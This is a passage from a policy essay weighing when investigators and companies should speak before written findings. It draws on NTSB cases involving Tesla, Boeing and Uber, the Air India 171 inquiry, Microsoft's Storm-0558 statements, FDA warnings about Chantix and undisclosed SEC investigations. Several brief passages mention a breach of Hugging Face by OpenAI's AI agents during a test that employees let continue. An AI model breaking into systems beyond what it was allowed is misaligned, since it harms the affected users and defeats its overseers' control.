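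The board eventually assigned the car a larger role than Tesla had. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the area in front of the barrier because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Tesla's weak monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention contributed. Tesla had correctly said that Huang did not react and that earlier damage to the barrier made the impact worse, but it had left out the steering.

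### Boeing in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. Boeing signed a party agreement two days later, and by March the NTSB had written to remind the company of its terms.

On 25 June 2024 Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president at Boeing, held a media briefing about quality at its factories. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that she had released non-public information about an open investigation and speculated about possible causes. The board had verified that some of what she said "was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB". Boeing had therefore either misinformed the public or given reporters evidence it should have given to investigators.

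The NTSB also complained in its letter that Lund had misled the public about the investigation's purpose by portraying it as a search for the person responsible for the door plug work. Its other complaint was about Boeing's chief engineer, who had said a week earlier that a separate incident, in which a Southwest Airlines 737 rolled and yawed in flight, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing". The NTSB was still investigating that incident and had not ruled out either.

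In a news release, the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the board also objected that Lund had analysed facts it had already made public. The sanctions were these:

- Boeing lost access to the information that the NTSB produced as it built the factual record.
- It lost its place as a party to the investigative hearing in August, so it could not question other participants.
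- The NTSB said it would subpoena company witnesses to that hearing, and it planned to interview Lund.
- The NTSB reported the release to the Justice Department, whose Fraud Division was investigating whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement over two fatal crashes.

The board considered removing Boeing from the investigation but decided against it, without explaining why. One advantage of the milder sanction was that Boeing still had to protect investigative information and could lose its status if it broke the rules again, whereas Tesla had been free to talk after leaving its agreement.

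Boeing apologised, and its spokesperson said the comments were meant "to make clear our responsibility in the accident" but had "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information", according to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024). Tesla had blamed someone else, while Boeing said it was accepting responsibility. Both broke the agreement because it restricts who may explain an accident, however fair the explanation.

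### The international version

For civil air accidents, most countries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Like the American rules, it excludes assigning blame from the investigation's purpose. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that built, registered or operated the aircraft send representatives, who see the evidence but may not reveal it without the lead country's consent.

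Under Annex 13, the lead country must send the other countries involved a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. It also gives the other countries a draft of the final report for comment. It can recommend urgent safety action at any point in the investigation.

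Some records have special protection, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and medical information. Investigators may use them, but a country should not release them for other purposes unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The worry is that pilots and witnesses will speak less freely if they expect their words to be made public.

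### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau released its *Preliminary Report* (2025) 30 days later. The foreword describes the information as preliminary and subject to change, and repeats that the investigation's only aim is to prevent accidents.

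The report described how the two engines' fuel control switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" one after the other, seconds after take-off, but it did not explain why. In the passage of the report that StratPost's *Timeline* reproduces, "one of the pilots is heard asking the other why did he cutoff" in the cockpit recording, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify either speaker or publish a transcript.

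AFP correctly reported in Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025) that the AAIB had drawn no conclusions and blamed nobody. Others drew incompatible conclusions from the same report. Aviation A2Z (2025), an aviation news site, wrote on the day of publication that the focus had "narrowed sharply on human factors" and that the pilots had moved the switches by accident. The New Indian said the AAIB had ruled out pilot error. Even SKYbrary, a specialist safety site, wrote in *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* that the recording "confirms" that one pilot's action cut the fuel, though the same sentence called the disclosure incomplete.

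India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told Parliament in August that the preliminary report was factual and contained no conclusion. This was true, but the AAIB had chosen to include the one exchange that bears on whether a pilot moved the switches, and had left out what readers would need to interpret it, such as who spoke and what else the pilots said. Its two sentences on the exchange, though accurate, drew public attention to the two dead pilots and gave nobody the means to clear either of them.

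The AAIB had no easy alternative. If it had left the exchange out, the movement of the switches alone would have raised the same suspicion, and a later leak of the recording would have looked like proof of a cover-up. A full transcript would have answered some questions but exposed protected material before investigators had analysed it. Of the two, leaving the exchange out seems to me the better rule for preliminary reports, because readers can understand a fact about the switches without the context they would need for a fragment of conversation.

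The gap then lasted much longer than Annex 13 intends. On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB issued an interim statement without findings and asked the public and media not to speculate, according to the news agency IANS in *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026). In July 2026 the AAIB told India's Supreme Court that it had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. On 18 November, 17 months after the crash, the final report was still unpublished, and the government's lawyer told the court that the inquiry was at the "fag end", according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026).

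The captain's father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, has asked the court for an independent investigation. He alleges that AAIB officials visited his home and implied that his son had cut off the fuel. If he is right, investigators privately suggested to the family a judgement they had declined to make in public. The court chose to wait for the official findings before deciding whether to order anything further, according to Zee News' *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules*.

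The AAIB has also resisted calls to release more of the evidence. *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it claimed an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to the public or any outside committee. Annex 13 is less strict, since it lets an authority weigh the benefits of disclosure. The bureau also paraphrased part of the recording a month after the crash, which is in tension with its claim.

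### Where the control runs out

These rules apply only to people who take part in an investigation. The Federation of Indian Pilots, which has no official role in the Air India inquiry, has publicly challenged the preliminary report. According to Mint's *Air India AI 171 crash*, the report found that the aircraft's emergency turbine was supplying hydraulic power about four seconds after the fuel interruption, but the federation said this took about 18 seconds in its simulator tests. The federation may be wrong, but the AAIB could hardly dispute its claim without publishing analysis early. In September the federation asked for a formal role in reviewing the draft report, according to ETV Bharat's *AI171 Crash Probe* (2026).

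A rule that only one body may speak for an investigation depends on that body speaking. Under the NTSB's guidance, regular factual briefings are a normal part of its work. If investigators publish one short report and then say almost nothing for a year, journalists and families will turn to people who know less.

The penalties are limited too. The NTSB took away Tesla's and Boeing's access to information from its investigations rather than fining them, and losing access matters most to a company that needs the investigators' evidence. After a plane crash, investigators hold the wreckage and the flight recorders, so a manufacturer shut out of the inquiry may not learn what failed. Tesla had less to lose because it could read its cars' data itself.

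An AI developer would be closer to Tesla's position. OpenAI held the records of what its agents did inside its systems. If investigators had excluded OpenAI from an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have lost access to little besides Hugging Face's side of the evidence, while the investigators would have lost the people who understood the models. An AI version of the NTSB, which some bills propose, would need a penalty that harms the developer more than it harms the investigation.

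## Why wait for written findings?

The NTSB's rules keep companies silent for months and leave the public waiting, so they need good reasons. Defenders of such rules say that early accounts are often wrong and hard to correct, influence witnesses, and lock investigators into a position. They also say that early accounts are unfair to people who cannot yet see the evidence, and that companies share less when they expect publicity. The evidence is good for some of these claims and thin for others.

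### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel as the operator, to take over if the system failed. The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle, "I suspect preliminarily it appears that the Uber would likely not be at fault", according to MediaPost's *Self-Driving Uber Car Not At Fault, Say Early Police Findings*. She cited the operator, who had described the collision as "like a flash", but did not rule out charges against the operator. Moir also said the crash would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", with a human or a computer driving, because Herzberg came out of the shadows, as KTAR's *Police* (2018) reported.

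Her officers tested this three days after her interview. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle on Herzberg's likely path, in the same lighting, while another drove the car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, a distance a car at 45 mph covers in nearly ten seconds. An officer driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian will spot one sooner than a driver who expects an empty road. But the NTSB also found that the operator had a clear view of Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

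The NTSB published its findings 20 months after the crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety practices contributed. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked their camera footage. It had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber's system detected Herzberg but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber told the board that its revised software would have recognised her and braked more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

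Moir was partly right. The NTSB does not assign fault, and a police chief who talks about fault usually means criminal fault. In March 2019 the county prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But Moir was wrong to say that almost any driver would have struggled to avoid the crash.

She made the mistake because the first evidence to arrive is usually the easiest to collect, such as a statement from someone at the scene. That person may have an interest in the outcome, as the operator did. The streaming records had to come from other companies, and the visibility test had to wait for a suitable night.

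Journalists then repeated her remark with fewer qualifications. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) kept the word "likely", but MediaPost's headline left it out. A commentator in Techdirt's *Tempe Police Chief Indicates The Uber Self-Driving Car Probably Isn't At Fault* wrote that worries about self-driving cars were about to "look silly".

Two bad cases can't show how often early accounts are wrong, and accounts that turn out to be right attract less attention. It is also hard to show that Moir's remark did practical harm. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. The damage was mostly to her own department. Critics said she had eroded public trust, and she told Phoenix New Times that she regretted the distraction from the tragedy.

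### Microsoft's theory of the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in more than 500 personal accounts. They forged logins with a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to certify that a login was genuine. Microsoft's staff drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major hacking incidents for the US government.

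Microsoft announced an answer on 6 September. In Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company described these steps:

1. In April 2021 a system that used the key crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump.
2. A software fault allowed the key to remain in the dump, which should not have contained it.
3. The dump left the secure network and ended up on one connected to the internet.
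4. The hackers broke into the account of an engineer who had access to the dump.

Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the hackers taking the key, and called this account "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the earlier steps, including the key's presence in the dump, as findings. It had never found a dump containing the key, and had only worked out that the key could have ended up in one.

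Microsoft realised this soon after publishing and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November. When the board asked whether it would correct the post, the company replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post. By then the board had questioned the company repeatedly and was finishing its report. The delay was one of seven reasons the board gave for judging Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

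Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". It had some basis for this, since the correction didn't change the list of victims or the advice to customers. The board disagreed, because a company that doesn't know how intruders got in can't be sure it has shut them out. Customers who believed Microsoft's mistaken explanation had no reason to worry that the intruders might still have a way in.

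Microsoft's private advice also sent people in the wrong direction. Based on what the company first told it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the hackers were taking login tokens from victims' own devices. Its staff spent two days collecting as many devices as they could.

The same case provides the best argument against waiting for certainty. Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, until it was surer of the cause. Meanwhile, CISA was trying to reproduce the attack without the key, and it got a detailed briefing only after it contacted Microsoft. Investigators need to exchange theories early. The risk comes from presenting a theory as a finding, and it is greater in public because more people rely on the statement and fewer know how to test it.

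### What corrections leave behind

Some news coverage dropped Microsoft's caveat. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks* and TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* both presented the theory as fact in their headlines, although TechTarget later added a note about the correction. Someone who read either article in September 2023 probably would not have gone back to it the following March.

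A claim can keep influencing people after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that flammable materials had been stored carelessly in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the flammable materials when they answered questions about the fire, though they did so less if the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. People seem to prefer a wrong explanation to none, which is a problem for investigators who can rule out a theory before they have a replacement.

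Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after a correction differ widely. A 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. People who had read a false claim and its correction still differed from people who had read neither by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, so by this estimate a correction leaves much of the damage in place. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the corrected claim and people's later beliefs, which would mean that a correction removes nearly all of the damage.

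Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, and worse when they come late or when the source was credible. Microsoft was therefore well placed to correct its own mistake but lost much of that advantage by waiting six months.

A quick correction arguably fixes most of the problem with early statements, at least on the smaller estimate, but everyone in these experiments reads the correction. Outside the laboratory, many people never see it, and even those who do may be confused, as the NTSB complained in its 2024 letter to Boeing.

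### Witnesses, suspects and investigators

The worry that witnesses adjust their memories has experimental support. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 mph on average, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated about 32 mph. If one verb in a question can change witnesses' estimates, a police chief's description of the crash on the evening news probably can too.

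Suspects have a reason to adapt their accounts deliberately. The Tempe operator told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet display just before the crash. Streaming records and the tablet's data contradicted her. If she had known which records investigators would obtain, she could have given an account that fitted them.

This argument is weaker when the main evidence is a machine's record, as in the Hugging Face breach. News coverage cannot change an agent's logs if somebody has preserved them. It can still affect what the employees who decided to let a test continue remember and are willing to say, and investigators depend on their accounts. Publicity also brings in evidence, as it did when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records.

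Investigators may also adapt by defending what they have already said. Microsoft had written in a September post that its technical investigation "has concluded", so correcting the post meant admitting that the theory was unproven and the case was still open. Even in the correction, it kept a broader version of the theory as its "leading hypothesis", although it still had no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly.

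It is hard to tell from outside whether Microsoft's delay was due to stubbornness. Its answer about privileged advice suggests that its lawyers may have been a cause. In Tempe, Moir's remark did not stop her officers from carrying out the visibility test and obtaining the streaming records that undermined it. Investigators can also become attached to a theory they have told no one about, and staying silent in public doesn't prevent that.

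### What publicity does to jurors

People who judge a case may also read about it first. Researchers have studied this more than any other part of the argument, mostly with mock jurors. In a typical experiment, volunteers read news stories about a defendant, watch a recorded trial days later and give a verdict. The researchers compare their verdicts with those of volunteers who read unrelated stories.

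In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between reading negative publicity about a defendant and judging them guilty. The effect is fairly small but could matter in a close case. If half of all participants voted guilty, a correlation of that size would mean that about 58% of those who had read the negative stories did so, compared with 42% of the others. The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, reported in 2014 that the wider research points in the same direction.

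Favourable stories can also make people less likely to think a defendant guilty, according to *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University that pooled 98 results. The size of the effect depended on factors such as the delay before the verdict, whether the case was real, and whether the study had been published.

In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy tested whether group discussion removes the bias, as courts often assume it does. They formed 96 mock juries from 495 people and used the real case of a babysitter charged with murdering a baby. Juries whose members had all read stories critical of the prosecution acquitted every time, according to the University of South Florida. Those whose members had all read stories against the defendant convicted 38% of the time. The evidence may have been weak enough for most juries to acquit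 anyway. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with reassuring statements, such as Moir's, as well as accusing ones.

One reason to wait is that people interpret new evidence in light of what they already think. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough had mock jurors read news articles a week before watching a murder trial. The articles changed their verdicts and how credible they found the defendant, and led them to interpret the trial evidence in favour of the side they already preferred. Palo Alto University describes an experiment with 648 mock jurors in which the bias could spread during deliberation to jurors who had read none of the coverage. Juries that mixed people who had read opposite accounts could be less biased. A judge's instruction to ignore the news has limited effect, according to Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on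 Me* (2019).

Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, argues in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that researchers and lawyers have massively overstated how much publicity matters in real trials. Mock trials do leave out a lot. Some use only transcripts or audio recordings, according to *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a meta-analysis on another question about juries. However, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* followed a real trial with mock jurors who included 115 people eligible for jury service. Coverage swayed those who had come across it in daily life about as much as those who had read it for the experiment.

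### Regulators, markets and the public

None of these experiments tested regulators, who should be better able than jurors to resist the effects of publicity. Regulators see the whole file, often over months, and they usually have to give written reasons, which a court may review. But unlike jurors, they also choose which evidence to look for, so an early belief could affect what they collect. The juror studies are weak evidence that publicity biases regulators, and they don't show how large any bias would be.

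Investors have money at stake and can change their minds quickly, so a wrong statement probably distorts a share price for less time than it distorts a juror's impression. But investors who sold because of the statement don't get their money back when the price recovers.

The public is probably more vulnerable to early explanations than the mock jurors were. A juror hears the evidence after the publicity, while most people who read about the Tempe crash in March 2018 never read the NTSB's report. The experiments may therefore understate how long ordinary readers keep believing an early explanation. A reader usually has less power over the outcome than a juror does, but together readers affect what officials feel free to do.

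### Fairness and cooperation

A person under investigation can't properly respond to a conclusion without knowing the evidence for it. This concern resembles the presumption of innocence in criminal law, but it applies even to people who haven't been charged. Moir's remark in effect attributed the crash to Herzberg, who was dead. Her family could not have challenged the claim about shadows without a test like the one the police had yet to carry out.

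The usual reply is that if officials say nothing, the public often hears mainly the accused company's version, as it did in the first weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Officials can also publish the evidence together with the accusation, so that the accused can answer it. They rarely do this early because it would expose the records they are using to check people's accounts.

The claim that companies share less when they expect publicity is the hardest to check, because nobody can count what a company held back. METR let this concern affect parts of its report. Many footnotes in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report contain only the word "Anonymized", which suggests that some sources wanted protection. But Microsoft knew that the board would publish a report, and the board still thanked it for its full cooperation.

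Legal protection, like silence, can encourage companies to share information with investigators. In the United States, people who sue for damages after an accident cannot use any part of the NTSB's report as evidence. A company that helps the NTSB therefore has less to fear from the published report, and the public can still read it.

### Why the findings should be written

Written findings let other people see how an investigator reached a conclusion. The NTSB separated the facts of the Tempe crash from its analysis, so a reader can accept the measurements and dispute the conclusion. It described the police visibility test in detail, including its slow speed, and noted that the test did not reproduce the car's and pedestrian's positions in the crash. It also listed what it had ruled out, such as fatigue and mechanical faults. Moir gave no evidence that others could use to check her statement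 that the crash would have been hard to avoid.

Written findings also put the claim on record. Someone who misspeaks in an interview can later say that a reporter misunderstood, but an error in a report has to be corrected in the text. Microsoft left its original post in place below the correction, so anyone can compare the two.

Microsoft's post shows, though, that a written account is not enough. It was long, technical and confident, but it presented the crash dump as a finding without any evidence that the dump had held the key. Readers also can't check some of the Cyber Safety Review Board's claims, because the footnotes contain only "Anonymized" or refer to private meetings. But the board marked where its evidence was hidden and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the hackers had obtained the key.

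### Causes and facts

Most of these arguments are much stronger against explaining an incident than against confirming facts about it.

| Argument for waiting | Against explaining the cause | Against confirming a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Early accounts are often wrong | Strong, since the cause usually takes longest to establish | Weak, if the speaker has checked the fact |
| Corrections don't fully work | Fairly strong, though the size of the effect is disputed | Weaker, since checked facts need fewer corrections |
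| Witnesses and suspects adapt | Moderate | Strong for details that investigators are using to test people's accounts |
| Investigators get locked in | Moderate, with little direct evidence | Weak |
| The accused can't reply | Strong | Weak, unless the fact points to one person |
| Companies share less | Uncertain | Uncertain, and mostly a reason to protect raw records |

On 19 March 2018, the police could safely have confirmed that an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself, that an operator was at the wheel, and that Herzberg was not on a crosswalk. All of this was still true when the NTSB published its report. But releasing only the crosswalk detail would have directed blame towards her.

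The difficult cases are explanations that sound like facts. Moir's remark that Herzberg "came from the shadows" sounded like a description of the video, but it also implied something about what a driver could have seen. Microsoft's statement that the key was in the crash dump sounded as though someone had checked. A speaker can often catch this mistake by asking whether anyone could produce the evidence that day, and Microsoft's engineers could not have produced a dump with the key in it.

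## When is it right to speak before the findings?

The arguments for waiting are weakest when people are still in danger, because they can't protect themselves from a risk they haven't heard of. On 16 July, Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens, before it knew whose AI agents had broken in. If it had waited for the reports of late August, users would have spent six more weeks using tokens that an intruder might have.

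There are other arguments for speaking early. Silence gives insiders an advantage over everyone else, and a leak may end it anyway. Publicity prompts other victims and witnesses to come forward. And if a company is investigating itself, people can't take its conflict of interest into account unless they know about the inquiry.

Drug safety is a good area for testing these arguments. Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has told the public about suspected side effects while still investigating them, and researchers can use prescription records to see how doctors and patients responded.

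### The first warning about Chantix

In guidance issued in March 2007, the FDA said it would sometimes speak publicly about drug safety while still deciding whether to act, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Promises to Improve Drug-Safety Communication* (2007). The director of its drug centre wanted doctors and patients to be able to consider the information "despite uncertainties in the data", The Pharma Letter's *FDA guidance on drug safety communication* reported.

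On 20 November 2007 FDA published *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review*, a notice about Chantix (varenicline), a pill that helps people stop smoking. Some patients had reported suicidal thoughts, and others had behaved aggressively or erratically. FDA began the notice by saying that it had not concluded that the drug caused these problems, was not advising doctors to stop prescribing it, and had not decided whether to take any action.

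The FDA then gave the evidence on both sides. Many patients had become depressed within days or weeks of starting Chantix. Some patients had no history of mental illness, and some had not stopped smoking. But people who give up smoking often have withdrawal symptoms, with or without a drug, and an existing mental illness can get worse. The FDA also pointed out that alcohol appeared to have played a part in one patient's death that the press had covered heavily.

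The FDA's advice was useful whatever the cause turned out to be. The agency told doctors to watch for changes in mood and behaviour, and told patients to contact their doctor if they noticed any and to be careful about driving. It also asked everyone to report side effects and promised to publish its conclusions when it finished its analysis.

### From suspicion to a boxed warning

The first update came within eleven weeks, on 1 February 2008. FDA's *Important Information on Chantix (varenicline)* (2008) described a link as "increasingly likely", and Pfizer, the manufacturer, added warnings to the label. On a press call that day, an official described "a number of compelling cases" (FDA transcript, 2008). In July 2009 the agency required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and told the public that there was a "small, but real risk" of serious effects (FDA, 2009).

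The FDA based its boxed warning for Chantix (varenicline) on case reports, which have no comparison group. Smokers are more likely than other people to have mental health problems before they take any drug. Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, argued that patients and doctors would read the warning as a claim that Chantix caused the psychiatric symptoms, which case reports could not establish.

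The FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011) reviewed two studies that the agency had sponsored. Neither found that Chantix patients were hospitalized for psychiatric problems more often than people using nicotine replacement, such as patches. The FDA kept the boxed warning, which was defensible at the time because the studies counted only hospital admissions and one of them could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

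The FDA had also required the manufacturers to run a large trial, known as EAGLES, which reported in 2016. It enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of them with a psychiatric diagnosis, and assigned them at random to Chantix, another drug called Zyban, nicotine patches or a placebo. The FDA (2016) published these results, among others:

| Outcome | Chantix | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
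|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric side effects, patients with no diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric side effects, patients with a diagnosis | 12.2% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, no diagnosis | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, with a diagnosis | 18% | 13% | 8% |

In September 2016, 10 of 19 outside advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, 4 to change it and 5 to keep it, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA removed it on 16 December, nine years after the first notice. It concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially for people with a mental illness. Its suspicion in 2007 was therefore reasonable, although its language in 2009 was too strong.

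### What the warnings cost

Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, counted prescriptions before and after the warnings. In the US Veterans Health Administration, the number of patients taking varenicline each quarter fell from 32,581 to 10,182 within a year of the February 2008 advisory, while the number using nicotine replacement rose by about 17,900. Many patients had probably switched to a less effective treatment.

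The researchers calculated that if use had stayed at its 2008 level, 411,712 more veterans would have taken the drug between 2009 and 2016, and about 20,500 more would have stopped smoking. They estimated that the lower use led to 454 deaths, but acknowledged that readers might find the figure speculative. It could be too low, since they assumed that use would not have kept growing. But the veterans' service had also issued its own warnings, under pressure from a congressional hearing where Chantix was called a "suicide-inducing drug". In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by less, 38%.

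Other critics have put the death toll much higher. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* cites an estimate of 17,000 avoidable deaths a year nationally from cardiovascular disease. This looks too high. Quarterly prescriptions nationwide fell by about 1.5 million between late 2007 and early 2014. Even if each lost prescription had been for a separate patient, applying the ratio of deaths to missed treatments from the veterans' study would give roughly 6,500 deaths a year.

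It is hard to say how much of the fall in use was due to the cautious notice of November 2007. Use in both the veterans' service and Medicaid peaked in the first quarter of 2008, after that notice, and fell after the firmer advisory. National prescriptions peaked a quarter earlier, though, so the notice may have had an immediate effect. The estimate of 454 deaths begins in 2009, so it mostly covers the period when the boxed warning was in force.

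Lifting the warning did not undo its effects quickly. At the end of 2018 the veterans' service still had 42% fewer varenicline patients than at the peak. Medicaid prescriptions nationally had passed their old peak by then, though the programme had also grown. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* (Machado, Katz and colleagues, 2025) found that prescribing in Kansas was rising before the FDA removed the boxed warning and levelled off afterwards, although the average for the following year was higher.

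### What silence would have cost

The FDA did not know in 2007 that Chantix would turn out to be fairly safe. If the drug had been as dangerous as some reports suggested and the FDA had said nothing, tens of thousands of patients would have taken it without knowing to call a doctor if their mood suddenly changed. The FDA noted in 2016 that many people's symptoms went away once they stopped taking the drug, so early advice could have prevented harm.

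The public was also going to hear about Chantix whatever the FDA did, because the press had already covered the patient's death. Without the agency's notice, readers would have had an alarming story with no context about alcohol and nicotine withdrawal and no guidance on what to do.

Publicity brought in evidence too. The widely reported death prompted the FDA to ask Pfizer for similar cases, and the notice asked patients and doctors to report more. Such reports are hard to interpret, since people who have read that a pill causes depression are more likely to blame the pill when they feel low. They can help investigators find cases, but they are a poor measure of how common those cases are. This problem is smaller for AI incidents if developers have kept their logs, because logs record events, such as the break-ins Anthropic found, whether or not anyone is looking for them.

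A false alarm would have done little harm in the invented clinic case, but the Chantix case shows that one can lead to deaths when people give up something that was protecting them. Anyone issuing an early warning needs to compare the suspected harm with what the audience will probably do instead.

### What people do after a warning

The FDA had asked doctors to watch patients more closely, and many stopped prescribing the drug. A review of 49 studies of FDA warnings published between 1990 and 2010 also found that advisories asking for closer monitoring generally reduced use of the drug, while monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. The size of the response was hard to predict. Some warnings had strong, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none (Gaffney, 2012). *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries,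 Denig and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results in a review of safety letters to health professionals.

The most worrying evidence concerns antidepressants. In 2003 the FDA began warning that they might be linked to suicidal thoughts in young people, and it wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviews 11 studies that met its standards for reducing bias. Only one measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Comparing periods before and after the warnings can't prove that they caused the deaths, but the order of events is a serious reason for concern.

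Telling people not to overreact may not be enough. In November 2007 the FDA said plainly that it was not advising doctors to stop prescribing Chantix, but it gave much less prominence to the danger of going without the drug, which for most patients was a greater chance of continuing to smoke. The FDA did weigh the risks of smoking when it announced the boxed warning in 2009, but prescribing had already dropped.

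### Who knows when nobody speaks

Some people know about an investigation even when it is undisclosed. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, investigates a company, SEC staff, the company's senior managers and their outside lawyers usually know. Shareholders usually don't, because companies do not have to disclose the investigation.

*Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) uses records of 12,861 investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. Of these, 3,948 concerned companies listed on the main American stock exchanges. The average one lasted slightly over three years. Only 19% were public by the tenth trading day, and 44% by the time they closed. After two years, the median company's shares trailed the market by about 9%.

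The researchers examined share dealing by company insiders in the 20 trading days before and after each undisclosed investigation opened. They found no unusual trading at the average company, but they did find it in the worst 11% of the sample, where the company later restated its accounts because of fraud or its shares collapsed. Soon after the investigation opened, insiders at these companies became about 50% more likely to sell on any given day, from a baseline of 3%. The extra selling came from corporate officers, who probably knew about the investigation, and not from independent directors. Share prices did not react, so the public apparently did not know about the investigations.

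This is good but not conclusive evidence that insiders can profit from silence. The researchers used the opening date as a stand-in for the day managers learned of the investigation, and executives at a failing company may have had other reasons to sell. The timing and the difference between officers and directors make those explanations less likely. The central finding also appeared in the version that Blackburne and colleagues published in 2021.

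This does not mean the SEC should announce every investigation. About 10% of listed companies were under investigation in an average year, while enforcement actions typically involve fewer than 1%, so announcing every case would harm many companies that never face a charge. Critics raised the same objection to a British proposal to name more firms under investigation. As a narrower alternative to disclosure, the researchers suggest barring officers who know about an investigation from trading. This would deal with the insiders' advantage, but investors would still be buying shares without knowing about the risk.

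Companies that stay silent about an investigation also risk someone else reporting it first. In November 2019 the sportswear company Under Armour confirmed civil and criminal investigations only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Dig's *New Research on Undisclosed SEC Investigations*. After a leak, the first public account may come from an anonymous source whose motives readers can't judge.

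### When a company investigates itself

If an AI developer says nothing about its inquiry into its own conduct, outsiders can't ask who is in charge, whether independent investigators are involved, or who can edit the findings. The developer can answer these questions on the first day without prejudging the incident, because they concern only the inquiry.

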